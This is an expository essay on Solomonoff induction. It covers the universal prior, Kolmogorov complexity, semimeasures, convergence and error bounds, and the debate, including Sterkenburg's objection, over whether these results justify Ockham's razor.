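# Solomonoff induction, the universal prior, and Hutter's trade-off between short theories and locating the observer

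## Induction as predicting the next bit

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It takes a sequence of data, considers every computer program that could have produced it, gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones, and uses the weighted programs to calculate a probability for what comes next. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) developed it in the early 1960s as an answer to the problem of induction, the old question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved things from observed ones.

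### The problem, and Solomonoff's version of it

David Hume gave the problem of induction its best-known form in the eighteenth century. People who have always found flames hot expect the next flame to be hot. Their only argument for this is that such expectations have come true before, and that argument is itself an induction. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic born in the second century, made a simpler objection that anyone who infers a general law from some instances may have missed one that refutes it, and nobody can check them all. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply to Sextus that his argument only rules out complete certainty in a generalization, which few people want anyway. That seems right, but it is a weaker reply to Hume, because someone who retreats from certainty to a probability of 0.99 still needs a reason to choose 0.99 over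 0.5.

To work out where the probabilities should come from, Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, first put problems of induction into a single form: extrapolate a very long sequence of symbols, which presumably contains all the information that the induction may use. He thought that almost all problems of induction, and perhaps all of them, fit this form. In the modern version, which Sterkenburg (2026) sets out in *Solomonoff Induction*, the symbols are 0s and 1s. At time $t$ the predictor has the bits $x_1 \dots x_t$ and must give a probability that the next bit, $x_{t+1}$, is a 1. It then sees that bit and predicts the one after it.

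A rain diary is already a string of bits, with 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. Rathmanner and Hutter write a classification task, such as labelling photographs as cat or dog, as a sequence that alternates items and labels and ends with an unlabelled item. The missing label is then the next symbol. Observations with more than two possible values need more bits each. A thermometer reading to the nearest degree fits easily into eight bits, which distinguish 256 values.

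All of an observer's experience can be written as one binary string that grows at its right-hand end. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, justifies this by noting that a neuron either fires or does not, which can be recorded as 1 or 0. A reader objected that this works only if time is discrete, since the gap between two impulses might take any of uncountably many lengths. The objection is fair, and the usual response is to record at a finite resolution, say one bit per neuron per millisecond, and accept the loss of any finer detail. For a model of evidence the loss looks small, because no observer can tell infinitely many gap lengths apart.

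### Programs as explanations

*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, an obituary by Gács and Vitányi (2011), recounts a conversation between Solomonoff and John McCarthy at the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence. McCarthy, one of the organizers, had suggested that every mathematical problem can be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered a counterexample, the problem of continuing a sequence from its initial segment. McCarthy wondered whether people who saw a machine produce the segment and then keep going would regard the further output as a reasonable extrapolation. The later theory is built mostly on this idea that a machine which reproduces the past also provides a prediction.

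A *program* is a finite list of instructions, which one can write as a string of bits. The program "print 01, then go back to the start" outputs 010101 without end. A *universal machine* is a fixed computer that can run any program, including programs for other computers. For example, a laptop emulating a pocket calculator takes a description of the calculator and some keystrokes, and prints what the calculator would have printed. Once we choose one universal machine as the reference machine, every program has a definite length in bits. An explanation of some data is then a program whose output begins with those data.

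Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this covers practically anything a scientist might propose, since a scientific model consists of precise rules, which a machine can follow. For theories that involve real chance, such as quantum mechanics, they let the machine read random bits as it runs. Sterkenburg is more cautious, because considering only the ways a computer could generate the data already assumes something about nature, and he finds that assumption hard to evaluate.

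Now take a short past, the ten bits 0101010101. Here are four programs that reproduce it, in words.

| Program | Output | Eleventh bit |
|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 0101010101 0101… | 0 |
| Print 01 five times, then 1 forever | 0101010101 1111… | 1 |
| Print 01 five times, then 0 forever | 0101010101 0000… | 0 |
| Print 01 five times, then the binary digits of π | 0101010101 1100… | 1 |

All four fit the ten bits perfectly, but two continue with a 0 and two with a 1. The same can be done with any string, because for any past and any continuation that a program can print, some program prints a stored copy of the past followed by that continuation. The next ten bits alone allow 1,024 continuations, and each has a program that prints it.

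More data does not solve this problem. If the next hundred bits continue the 0101 pattern, they rule out the last three programs in the table, but "print 01 fifty-five times, then 1 forever" fits all the data so far and still outputs a 1 next. Rathmanner and Hutter give an everyday example, in which a man walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He expects the next house to be number 4, but it would be number 5 if the builder had used the primes (Rathmanner and Hutter count 1 as a prime), as he might have.

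### Epicurus, Ockham and the length of a description

Two old maxims apply when several theories fit the evidence. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping them all. His followers gave the example of a dead body seen from far off. Poison, disease or an attack might have killed the man, and each remains a possible explanation until somebody goes to look. *Ockham's razor*, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the rule that one should prefer the simpler theory or, read strictly, keep only the simplest.

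Neither Epicurus's principle nor Occam's razor works well alone. Rathmanner and Hutter ask what Epicurus would make of a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. Someone who gave all such explanations equal weight could not use a watch to tell the time. A strict razor, on the other hand, discards theories that fit the data as well as the preferred one does, and one of those may be true. Solomonoff's theory combines the two principles by keeping every program that fits the data and giving shorter ones more weight. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, also singles out the use of multiple descriptions of the same data as a feature of Ray Solomonoff's invention.

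This needs a measure of simplicity, and program length supplies one. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on the reference machine $U$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. One is all 9s, and a one-line loop can print it. The other is random, and the shortest program for it must contain more or less the whole number. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is also short, but it fits a vast quantity of numbers, so it does not describe any one of them. Similarly, a program that prints the bits 01 five hundred times must store the count 500, which takes 9 bits. To print 01 a million times, it must store a 20-bit count. The string is then two thousand times longer, but the program is only about 11 bits longer.

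Strings like that are rare. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, and each program outputs at most one string. Hence fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that saves more than 10 bits. A past with a very short program is therefore unusual, which is some reason to take the program seriously. It does not prove that the *future* will follow that program, since the program in the second row of the table is also fairly short.

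The value of $K(x)$ depends on the choice of reference machine, since an instruction built into one machine may take many lines on another.

### Bayes' rule

Li and Vitanyi quote the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines induction as inferring a general law from particular instances. They prefer a broader notion of inductive reasoning, in which one reassigns a probability to a law as observations come in. *Bayes' rule* is the standard arithmetic for this. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$,

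$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of hypothesis $H$ before seeing the data; $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability that $H$ assigns to the data $D$; and the sum is over all the hypotheses, including $H$.

Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads, and you take one out without looking. Each has a prior probability of 1/2. You toss it three times and get three heads. The two-headed coin gives this result probability 1 and the fair coin gives it 1/8, so the probability that you hold the two-headed coin rises to 8/9. To forecast the fourth toss, you average the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by how likely you are to hold each coin, and get 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. You can make this forecast without deciding which coin you hold. Solomonoff's predictor works the same way, with programs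 in place of coins.

Unlike the coins, each program in the table outputs one definite sequence, so it gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0. Bayes' rule therefore eliminates the programs whose output conflicts with the data and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. Suppose that a program of length $\ell$ has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, and that on some machine the first program in the table takes 20 bits and the second 35. The ratio of their weights is $2^{15}$, or 32,768 to 1, both before and after the ten bits. If these were the only candidates, the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 32,768/32,769. Someone who started with the weights reversed would be just as confident that the next bit is 1, and would have applied the rule correctly.

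The predictions therefore depend on the choice of prior. According to Sterkenburg, Bayesian philosophers commonly hold that rationality requires coherent probabilities and correct updating but doesn't constrain which prior one starts with. On this view, a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, so no prior is universal. Solomonoff's theory is meant to provide a universal prior. Sterkenburg doubts that it does, and he particularly doubts that the preference for short programs is as important as its admirers claim. He attributes the predictor's success to giving *some* weight to every hypothesis in a very wide class, and finds it unclear what Ockham's razor adds to that.

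### From 1960 to 1971

Solomonoff had studied physics at the University of Chicago and discussed induction there with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to base probability on logic alone. In a 1960 report, written while he worked for a small research company in Massachusetts, Solomonoff proposed giving a sequence the probability $2^{-n}$ if its shortest binary description has $n$ digits. The problem is that there are $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$, so if each has a weight of $2^{-n}$, the weights for every length add up to 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. The report fixed this with an extra factor that shrinks with length, which Gács and Vitányi describe as ad hoc. His 1964 paper did better, but it still set out four separate models of induction, with heuristic arguments that the last three were equivalent.

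The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who had earlier given probability theory its standard axioms, arrived at the same measure of complexity independently and published it in 1965. He had come to it from questions about randomness and information. For Solomonoff it had been a means to an end: Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls it a side product of his work on induction. Few people seem to have noticed Solomonoff's papers until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968. (Gregory Chaitin, the third independent inventor, published his version in the same decade.)

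Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, supplied the rigorous mathematics in 1970 and 1971. According to Gács and Vitányi, he found Solomonoff's informal style difficult and built his own framework to study complexity and randomness, without intending to repair Solomonoff's. His framework nevertheless repaired Solomonoff's, and today's formula for the universal prior, Solomonoff's starting probability for every string, rests on Levin's definition. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, later extended the theory from predicting to acting. He also proposed judging a theory of the universe by its own length plus the length of the instructions for finding the observer inside it.

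Those added instructions address a problem with preferring short programs. A very short program can print every finite binary string in turn: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. It is far shorter than any serious physical theory, and its output includes every record that any observer has ever made. But the output also includes each of those records followed by a 0 and followed by a 1, so nobody could use the program to forecast tomorrow's weather.

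## The universal prior and what it guarantees

The universal prior, written $M$, has two standard definitions. In the first, $M(x)$ is the probability that a computer fed random bits prints an output that begins with $x$. In the second, $M(x)$ is a weighted average of the probabilities that the forecasting models in a very large class assign to $x$.

### Random bits on a monotone machine

The computer in the first definition is a *monotone machine*. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, describe it as having a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a work tape for its calculations. It moves along the input and output tapes in only one direction, so it can never change a bit it has written to the output.

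Let $U$ be a universal machine of this kind, and fill its input tape with the results of endless fair coin tosses. At the moment when $U$ prints the last bit of $x$, it has read some number of input bits. Those bits form a *minimal program* for $x$. A particular string of $\ell$ bits turns up at the start of the tape with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

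where the sum runs over the minimal programs and the star stands for whatever $U$ prints after $x$. No minimal program for $x$ is the beginning of another, because the machine would have finished printing $x$ before it read the extra bits. The programs therefore exclude one another as starts of the tape, and their weights add up to at most 1. This removes the infinite sum that troubled Solomonoff's report of 1960.

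Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reaches the same number by counting. It is the limit, as $l$ grows, of the fraction of the $2^l$ inputs of length $l$ that make the machine print output beginning with $x$. Every input counts equally, but a program 10 bits shorter than another has 1,024 times as many extensions to length $l$, so it contributes 1,024 times as much.

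The sum includes only programs whose output *begins* with $x$. The program that prints every finite string in turn has output starting with 0100011011, so it adds nothing to $M(x)$ for an $x$ that starts differently.

A toy machine, much too simple to be universal, shows how the sum works. If the first input bit is 0, it prints 1s forever. If the input starts with 10, it copies the rest of the input to the output. If the input starts with 11, it prints one 1 and nothing more. The minimal programs for the string 1 are 0, 101 and 11, so that string has probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 7/8. For the string 11 they are 0 and 1011, which gives 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. For the string 10 there is only 1010, which gives 1/16.

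### Semimeasures

Ordinary probabilities would add up differently. An output that begins with 1 and keeps going must begin with 11 or 10, yet those two strings have a total probability of 5/8, against 7/8 for the string 1. The missing 1/4 is the probability that the toy machine prints its 1 and stops. A universal machine has the same gap everywhere, since for any $x$ some programs print $x$ and then halt, or run forever without printing anything else. So $M$ is a *semimeasure*, a function $\nu$ that satisfies only

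$$\nu(\text{empty string}) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x).$$

We can't exclude every program that eventually stops printing, because no algorithm can identify them all. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print something later. If we keep these programs, an algorithm can approximate $M(x)$. It runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight to a running total when that program prints $x$. The total never decreases, and it converges to $M(x)$. A quantity that an algorithm can approach from below in this way is *lower semicomputable*. If we also had to subtract the weights of programs that later stop printing, the total would no longer be a reliable lower bound at any stage.

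The gap never closes, however long the string is. Wood and colleagues prove that at length $n$ the missing share of $M(x)$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program for the number $n$. This is because any program that prints $x$ can be preceded by the instruction "run what follows until it has printed $n$ bits, then stop", which adds only $K(n)$ bits plus a constant to the program's length.

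The predicted probability that the next bit after $x$ is 1 is $M(1 \mid x) = M(x1)/M(x)$. After a first output of 1, the toy machine gives 9/14 for another 1, 1/14 for a 0, and 4/14 for no further output. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the first two probabilities to sum to 1, which here gives 9/10 and 1/10. The rescaled prior is no longer lower semicomputable. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers this a small loss because the forecasts $M(1 \mid x)$ are not lower semicomputable even before rescaling.

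Some people interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if a binary sequence can encode everything an observer might see, it could also encode the end of the world, and he regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device. His reading seems better for the prediction problem, where a next bit always arrives.

### A mixture of forecasters

The second definition resembles the drawer with two coins, except that the drawer now holds every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Among them are a fair coin, a coin that lands heads one time in three, any weather model that a computer can run, and the forecaster that is certain of 010101 without end. The prior is their weighted average,

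$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ from below. The programs must mark their own ends, which takes a few extra bits and keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper included a mixture of this sort over computable probability distributions only. Hutter explains that no algorithm can list exactly those distributions, so no algorithm can approximate the mixture from below. Levin fixed this by enlarging the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Each of these is the output distribution of some monotone machine (leaving aside its value for the empty string), and an algorithm can list all the monotone machines. The mixture over the enlarged class is also a member of that class.

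The two definitions look different, since one adds up programs and the other averages probability distributions. The connection is that a program for $U$ has two parts, a code $c_i$ that tells $U$ to imitate machine $T_i$, and then the input for $T_i$. Grouping the programs by their codes gives

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\,\lambda_i(x),$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, fed random bits, prints an output that begins with $x$. This is already a mixture. It also shows how chance gets into a sum over programs. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs from *samplers*, which read their code from the tape and use the bits after it as random numbers. A sampler for the one-in-three coin contributes to $M$ through all the inputs that could follow its code.

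For a fixed reference machine, $M$ and $\xi$ are generally not equal, but neither is ever more than a constant factor larger than the other, however long the string. Wood and colleagues proved that the set of priors given by all universal monotone machines is exactly the set of mixtures with positive, lower semicomputable weights (again apart from the empty string).

### Dominance and log loss

Every term in the mixture is positive or zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

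$$M(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x) \quad \text{for every string } x,$$

with $w_i = 2^{-\ell(c_i)}$. This is *dominance*, and the guarantees for the predictor all follow from it.

The most direct one concerns *log loss*, a standard way to score forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability $q$ to the bit that then arrived loses $-\log_2 q$ bits. That is 0 for a certainty that came true, 1 for a probability of 1/2, and 2 for a probability of 1/4. The step-by-step probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to $-\log_2 \nu(x)$. Dominance then gives

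$$-\log_2 M(x) - \bigl(-\log_2 \nu_i(x)\bigr) \le -\log_2 w_i.$$

$M$'s total loss exceeds that of any rival in the class by at most the length of the rival's code in bits. Sterkenburg stresses that this holds on *every* sequence. The bound requires no assumption about where the data come from. Any other positive weights would give a bound of the same form, even if they did not favour short programs.

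Suppose a weather model with a 1,000-bit code loses 0.6 bits a day on the rain diary. After $t$ days, $M$ has lost at most $0.6t + 1{,}000$ bits. A forecaster that gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day loses exactly one bit a day, so if its code takes 10 bits, $M$ has also lost at most $t + 10$ bits. The weather model's limit becomes the lower one only after 2,475 days, or nearly seven years, and until then the weather model adds nothing to the guarantee. After a century, $M$'s average loss exceeds the weather model's by at most 0.03 bits a day.

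The bound also covers some sources that no program can describe. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is an uncomputable number. No forecaster in the class has the right value, but Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$ after $n_1$ heads in $n$ tosses, is computable and converges to it. $M$ loses at most a constant more than Laplace's rule does. Hutter concludes that $M$ can predict well even in an uncomputable world, provided that some computable predictor does well in it.

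### The convergence theorem

Low loss relative to rivals is one thing, and being close to the true probabilities is another. For the second we have to assume that there are true probabilities. Let a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generate the data, let $x_{<t}$ be the bits before time $t$, and let $M'$ be the rescaled version of $M$. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Bigl[\bigl(M'(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

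up to an additive constant that depends on the machine. Here $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce.

The proof takes the log-loss bound and translates it. With $\mu$ as the rival, the expected extra loss over all time is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in natural logarithms. At a single step, if the true probability of a 1 is $y$ and the forecast is $z$, the expected extra loss is

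$$y \ln\frac{y}{z} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z} \ge 2(y-z)^2.$$

Adding up the steps and dividing by two gives the theorem.

Hutter's 2007 paper has the constant $\ln 2$ where Solomonoff's theorem has half of it, because the two results measure error differently. The 2007 bound is for the squared Hellinger distance, which is the squared difference between the square roots of the forecast and the true probability, summed over both possible next bits. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter also obtains $\ln 2$ for squared error summed over all possible symbols. With two symbols and forecasts that sum to 1, the errors on 0 and 1 are the same size, so the sum is twice the error on either one, and the constant for a single symbol's error is half of $\ln 2$.

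If $\mu$ has a complexity of 100 bits, the total expected squared error over an infinite future is at most about 35, ignoring the additive constant. An infinite sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities (with probability 1). Each forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 3,500.

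Large total errors are very rare, though a bound on the average alone would not show this. In the 2007 paper Hutter cites a sharper result, that the total Hellinger error exceeds its bound by more than $c$ with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$, or about 1 in 22,000 for $c = 20$. Log loss has a heavier tail. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a bound on the total expected-loss excess that holds with probability $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$ and a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, this bound is roughly 1,300 nats, while the bound on the average is 69.

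Suppose the source involves no chance and a 20-bit program prints the sequence. Then $M$ gives every initial segment a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, so its total log loss never exceeds 20 bits. Each time $M$ gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 20 times.

Even a forecaster who knows $\mu$ makes errors when the source is random, so the useful measure is how many *more* errors a forecaster using $M'$ makes. The convergence theorem does not by itself bound this excess. In Hutter's example, the informed forecaster errs at step $n$ with probability about $1/n^2$ and the universal one with probability about $1/n$. The squared differences and the informed forecaster's errors both have finite sums, but the universal forecaster's errors do not. Hutter's error bound rules out this case. If both forecasters guess 0 or 1 at random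 according to their own probabilities, and the informed one makes $E$ errors on average, the excess is less than $H + \sqrt{2EH}$, where $H$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. For a 100-bit source, the excess is at most about 1,250 if the informed forecaster makes 10,000 errors on average, and about 11,800, or 1.2 per cent, if it makes a million.

### A long run of ones

Suppose the data so far are $n$ ones in a row, such as $n$ black ravens or $n$ sunrises. How probable is a 0 next? Hutter shows that, up to a constant factor,

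$$M(0 \mid 1^n) \approx 2^{-K(n)}.$$

It cannot be much smaller, for the same reason that the semimeasure gap cannot close. Any program that prints $n$ ones becomes a program for $n$ ones and a zero if we put in front of it "run what follows until it has printed $n$ bits, then print 0", at a cost of $K(n)$ bits plus a constant. It cannot be much larger either. The strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on exclude one another, so their $M$-values sum to at most 1, and an algorithm can approach those values from below. No list of weights with these two properties exceeds $2^{-K(n)}$ by more than a constant factor. (Dividing by $M(1^n)$ changes little, since a short program prints ones forever and keeps $M(1^n)$ above a fixed level.)

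A general recipe describes any number $n$ in about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, where the second term is for marking the end of the number. For an irregular number such as $n = 1{,}394{,}807$, that is 20 + 9 = 29 bits, and if the digits have no pattern, a program cannot shorten the first 20 bits by much. The probability of a 0 is then roughly $2^{-29}$, or 1 in 540 million. But $n = 1{,}048{,}576$ is $2^{20}$, so a program only needs to describe the exponent 20, which takes about 9 bits with the same recipe, and "two to the power of", which may take 4 bits. With 13 bits the probability is 1 in 8,192, some 65,000 times higher. Both figures leave out the constant factor, so only the large gap between them means much.

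Laplace's rule gives about one in a million at both numbers. Laplace reckoned that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. By the same rule, the chance that the sun rises on each of the next 1,826,213 days is only about 1/2, and the chance that it rises forever is zero, whatever the evidence, because the probabilities $1/(n+2)$ shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. By contrast, the numbers $2^{-K(n)}$ sum to at most 1, and under $M$ the probability that the ones continue forever approaches 1 as more ones are observed.

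$M$ assigns peaks of probability to round numbers. For example, it gives a higher probability to the world ending on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day nearby. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that programmers expected failures on 1 January 2000 and that the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. His better reply is that we rarely know where a count began. Nobody knows the number of today's sunrise, and averaging over the possible starting days smooths out the peaks. The peaks remain where the count is exact, though the finite sum limits how many there can be.

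### When the errors occur

All these theorems bound the total error without determining when the errors happen, and Hutter notes that after a fixed number of observations they guarantee nothing about the next one. For independent tosses of a coin, with a mixture over coins only, he states a bound for each step that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For $M$ and computable sources in general, the $2^{-K(n)}$ result is essentially the only single-step bound he could derive.

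An observer does not know $K(\mu)$ either, and so cannot tell how much of the total error is still to come. Hutter's 2007 paper also gives a bound on *future* error after $n$ observations, which replaces $K(\mu)$ with $K(n)$ plus the length of the shortest description of $\mu$ given the data so far. Suppose every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The convergence theorem allows on the order of a million errors, so its bound is useless here. But once the picture has appeared, "the same again" is a very short description, and the second bound allows only a few more errors.

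The few serious errors $M$ makes may still come at any time. For example, a source that prints $10^{100}$ ones and then zeros forever has a short program, perhaps a few dozen bits, so $M$ will make only a few dozen serious errors on it. But for the first $10^{100}$ steps the data are the same as those from a source that prints only ones, so $M$ becomes very confident that the next symbol will be 1, and is wrong at step $10^{100}+1$. Delaying the change until step $10^{10^{100}}$ would add only a few bits to the program.

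## Why short programs receive more weight

The bounds on $M$'s errors hold as long as every hypothesis has positive weight, even if short programs don't get more, so favoring short programs needs a separate argument. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The next number could be 250, because the formula $n^5 - 5n^4 - 15n^3 + 125n^2 - 224n + 120$ produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and 250 as $n$ goes from 1 to 5. Almost everyone would say 10, from the formula $2n$, although both formulas fit the first four numbers.

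### Random bits

Fair coin tosses produce a given 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024 and a given 15-bit program with probability 1/32,768, so the shorter one turns up 32 times as often. All toss sequences of the same length are equally likely, but more of them begin with the shorter program, as in Hutter's count of inputs.

The effect on the output is large. If you type a thousand bits at random, you get a thousand zeros with probability $2^{-1000}$, the same as any other string. If you type a *program* at random, and "print a thousand zeros" takes 30 bits, the probability is at least $2^{-30}$. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) describes algorithmic probability in this way, as a switch from random outputs to random programs. Suppose the programs must halt and none is the beginning of another. The *coding theorem* then states that the probability $m(x)$ of getting exactly $x$ satisfies

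$$-\log_2 m(x) = K(x) + \text{a bounded error}.$$

The shortest program for $x$ supplies the largest term in the sum. The infinitely many longer programs for $x$ together multiply the total by only a bounded factor. For $M$, as Sterkenburg points out, the total matches the shortest program's term less closely, and no constant factor bounds the difference.

The argument favours any individual simple sequence over an individual complex one, but it does not favour simple sequences as a group. The toy machine of the last section copies random bits to its output with probability 1/4, and almost all such outputs have no short description. A universal machine also has a copying program, so patternless sequences always receive a fixed share of $M$. Schmidhuber finds the same for machines that can revise their earlier output, so he considers Ockham's razor only partially justified there. An observer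 has a positive probability of living in a maximally complex universe, even though each such universe has probability zero.

The machine also matters, because simple patterns with low probability are common on some simpler devices. *Low complexity, low probability patterns* (2022) examines how this affects the argument. One device it covers is a finite state transducer, which converts one string into another using a small fixed memory. Under uniform sampling, predictions based on complexity were only 63 per cent accurate. In such cases the simpler of two hypotheses is still often the likelier one, but exceptions are not rare.

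This weighting assumes that the coin is fair, which needs its own justification. If the coin lands on 0 nine times in ten, a 15-bit program made up of zeros has a probability of about 0.21, and a 10-bit program made up of ones has a probability of one in ten billion. The *principle of indifference*, under which we assign equal probabilities when we have no reason to prefer one possibility, could justify a fair coin if we apply it to the machine's input. If we apply it directly to the outputs instead, every thousand-bit string has probability $2^{-1000}$, and the next bit is 0 with probability 1/2 whatever the earlier bits were, so we can't learn from them. The preference for simplicity therefore depends on applying the principle to inputs rather than outputs, and the principle alone gives no reason to do that.

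### Probabilities as code lengths

Suppose a weather station reports sun as 0, cloud as 10, rain as 110 and snow as 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so there is only one way to read 010110, as sun, cloud, rain. For any code of this kind, the codeword lengths satisfy the *Kraft inequality*,

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1.$$

The weights of minimal programs sum to at most 1 because no two codewords can begin the same string of coin tosses. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) applies the same inequality to whole programs, so the total probability of all outputs is also at most 1.

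Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some such code. We can therefore turn probabilities into code lengths, by giving an outcome of probability $p$ a codeword of $-\log_2 p$ bits, rounded up, and turn code lengths back into probabilities. The station's code corresponds to probabilities of 1/2 for sun, 1/4 for cloud, and 1/8 each for rain and snow.

The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that any decreasing function of complexity would express a preference for simplicity. One reason to use $2^{-\ell}$ is that, by the Kraft inequality, the weights never add up to more than 1. Weights that fall more slowly, such as $1.9^{-\ell}$, can have an infinite sum, because the number of available programs may nearly double with each extra bit.

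This arithmetic does not determine which hypothesis should have the short codeword. A weather station in Greenland could use 0 for snow, which would give snow a probability of 1/2. Someone who expects 250 after 2, 4, 6, 8 can use a code in which the long polynomial producing 250 has a short codeword. Sterkenburg concludes that compressibility is relative to a way of describing things, just as probability is relative to a distribution. Every predictor corresponds to some code and assigns higher probability to whatever has a shorter description in that code.

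### Infinitely many hypotheses

The probabilities of all programs must add up to 1, so at most a thousand programs can each have a probability of a thousandth or more. Likewise, only finitely many programs can reach any other threshold above zero, so every program beyond some length must fall below it. This is true whatever machine, coin or code we use.

This argument is hard to dispute, but it supports only a weak preference for simplicity. The thousand most probable programs could each be a billion bits long. A prior could rise with length up to a billion bits and only then fall, and no scientist will ever compare theories longer than that. So the argument doesn't make $2n$ more probable than the polynomial.

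The argument also has little to do with length. If we list the programs in a random order, their probabilities still have to approach zero along the list, and the same is true if we sort them by the number of 1s they contain and then by length. The conclusion would hold however we shuffled the probabilities among the programs.

### Sterkenburg's objection

Another defence of the razor starts from the convergence theorem. Solomonoff's predictors assign higher probability to simple continuations, and the theorem shows that these predictors are reliable, so preferring simplicity seems to lead to the truth. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) finds this argument suggested in many writings on the subject, including the standard textbook by Li and Vitányi. He replies that we can describe exactly the same predictors without mentioning simplicity.

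His reply uses a *representation theorem*. Its first part, a result of Wood and colleagues, is that universal machines fed with fair coin tosses give the same set of priors as mixtures of forecasters. To turn a mixture into a machine, they write each forecaster's weight as a sum of powers of two. A weight of 5/8, for example, is 1/2 + 1/8, so the forecaster gets one codeword of 1 bit and another of 3 bits. The weights add up to at most 1, so there are enough codewords for all the forecasters.

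Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, added that the coin need not be fair. We can use any computable source of input bits that is *continuous*, meaning that every infinite sequence has probability zero. A coin that lands on 0 nine times in ten qualifies. For each universal machine fed fair tosses, another universal machine gives exactly the same prior when fed the biased ones.

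Levin's basic construction assigns inputs to output strings. Suppose the prior we want gives the string 01 a probability of at least 0.30, and the inputs that so far lead to 01 have a total probability of 0.25 under the biased coin. We then assign 01 unused inputs with a total probability of up to 0.05. Long inputs have tiny probabilities under any continuous source, so we can get as close to 0.05 as we like. We repeat this as our estimates of the desired prior rise.

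The same paper shows that even a non-universal machine can produce the universal prior. On such a machine, the shortest program for some strings can be arbitrarily longer than on a universal one. The probabilities still agree because many long programs can have the same combined weight as one short program. For example, one 5-bit program has weight 1/32, which is also the combined weight of 32 programs of 10 bits.

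The argument for the razor looks much less impressive once we write the predictors as mixtures. Using these mixtures means assuming that the data come from an *effective* (lower semicomputable) source, and the theorem shows that the mixtures are reliable if that assumption is true. Any Bayesian mixture is reliable if its own assumption is true. For instance, a mixture over coins is reliable if the data come from a coin. In *Universal prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) repeats that the justification fails, and also doubts that compressibility is a good notion of simplicity.

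His doubt in the 2026 chapter about what the razor adds has the same basis. The proofs use dominance, which the predictors have however we represent them. Wood and colleagues also observe that the convergence proof needs only dominance, and they give an example that has dominance but is not a universal mixture. It assigns probability 1/2 to each possible first bit and half the universal prior's value to every longer string. They leave open whether the mixtures have any further advantage.

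The objection seems right about the argument it targets, because a proof that never uses the preference for short programs cannot be evidence for that preference.

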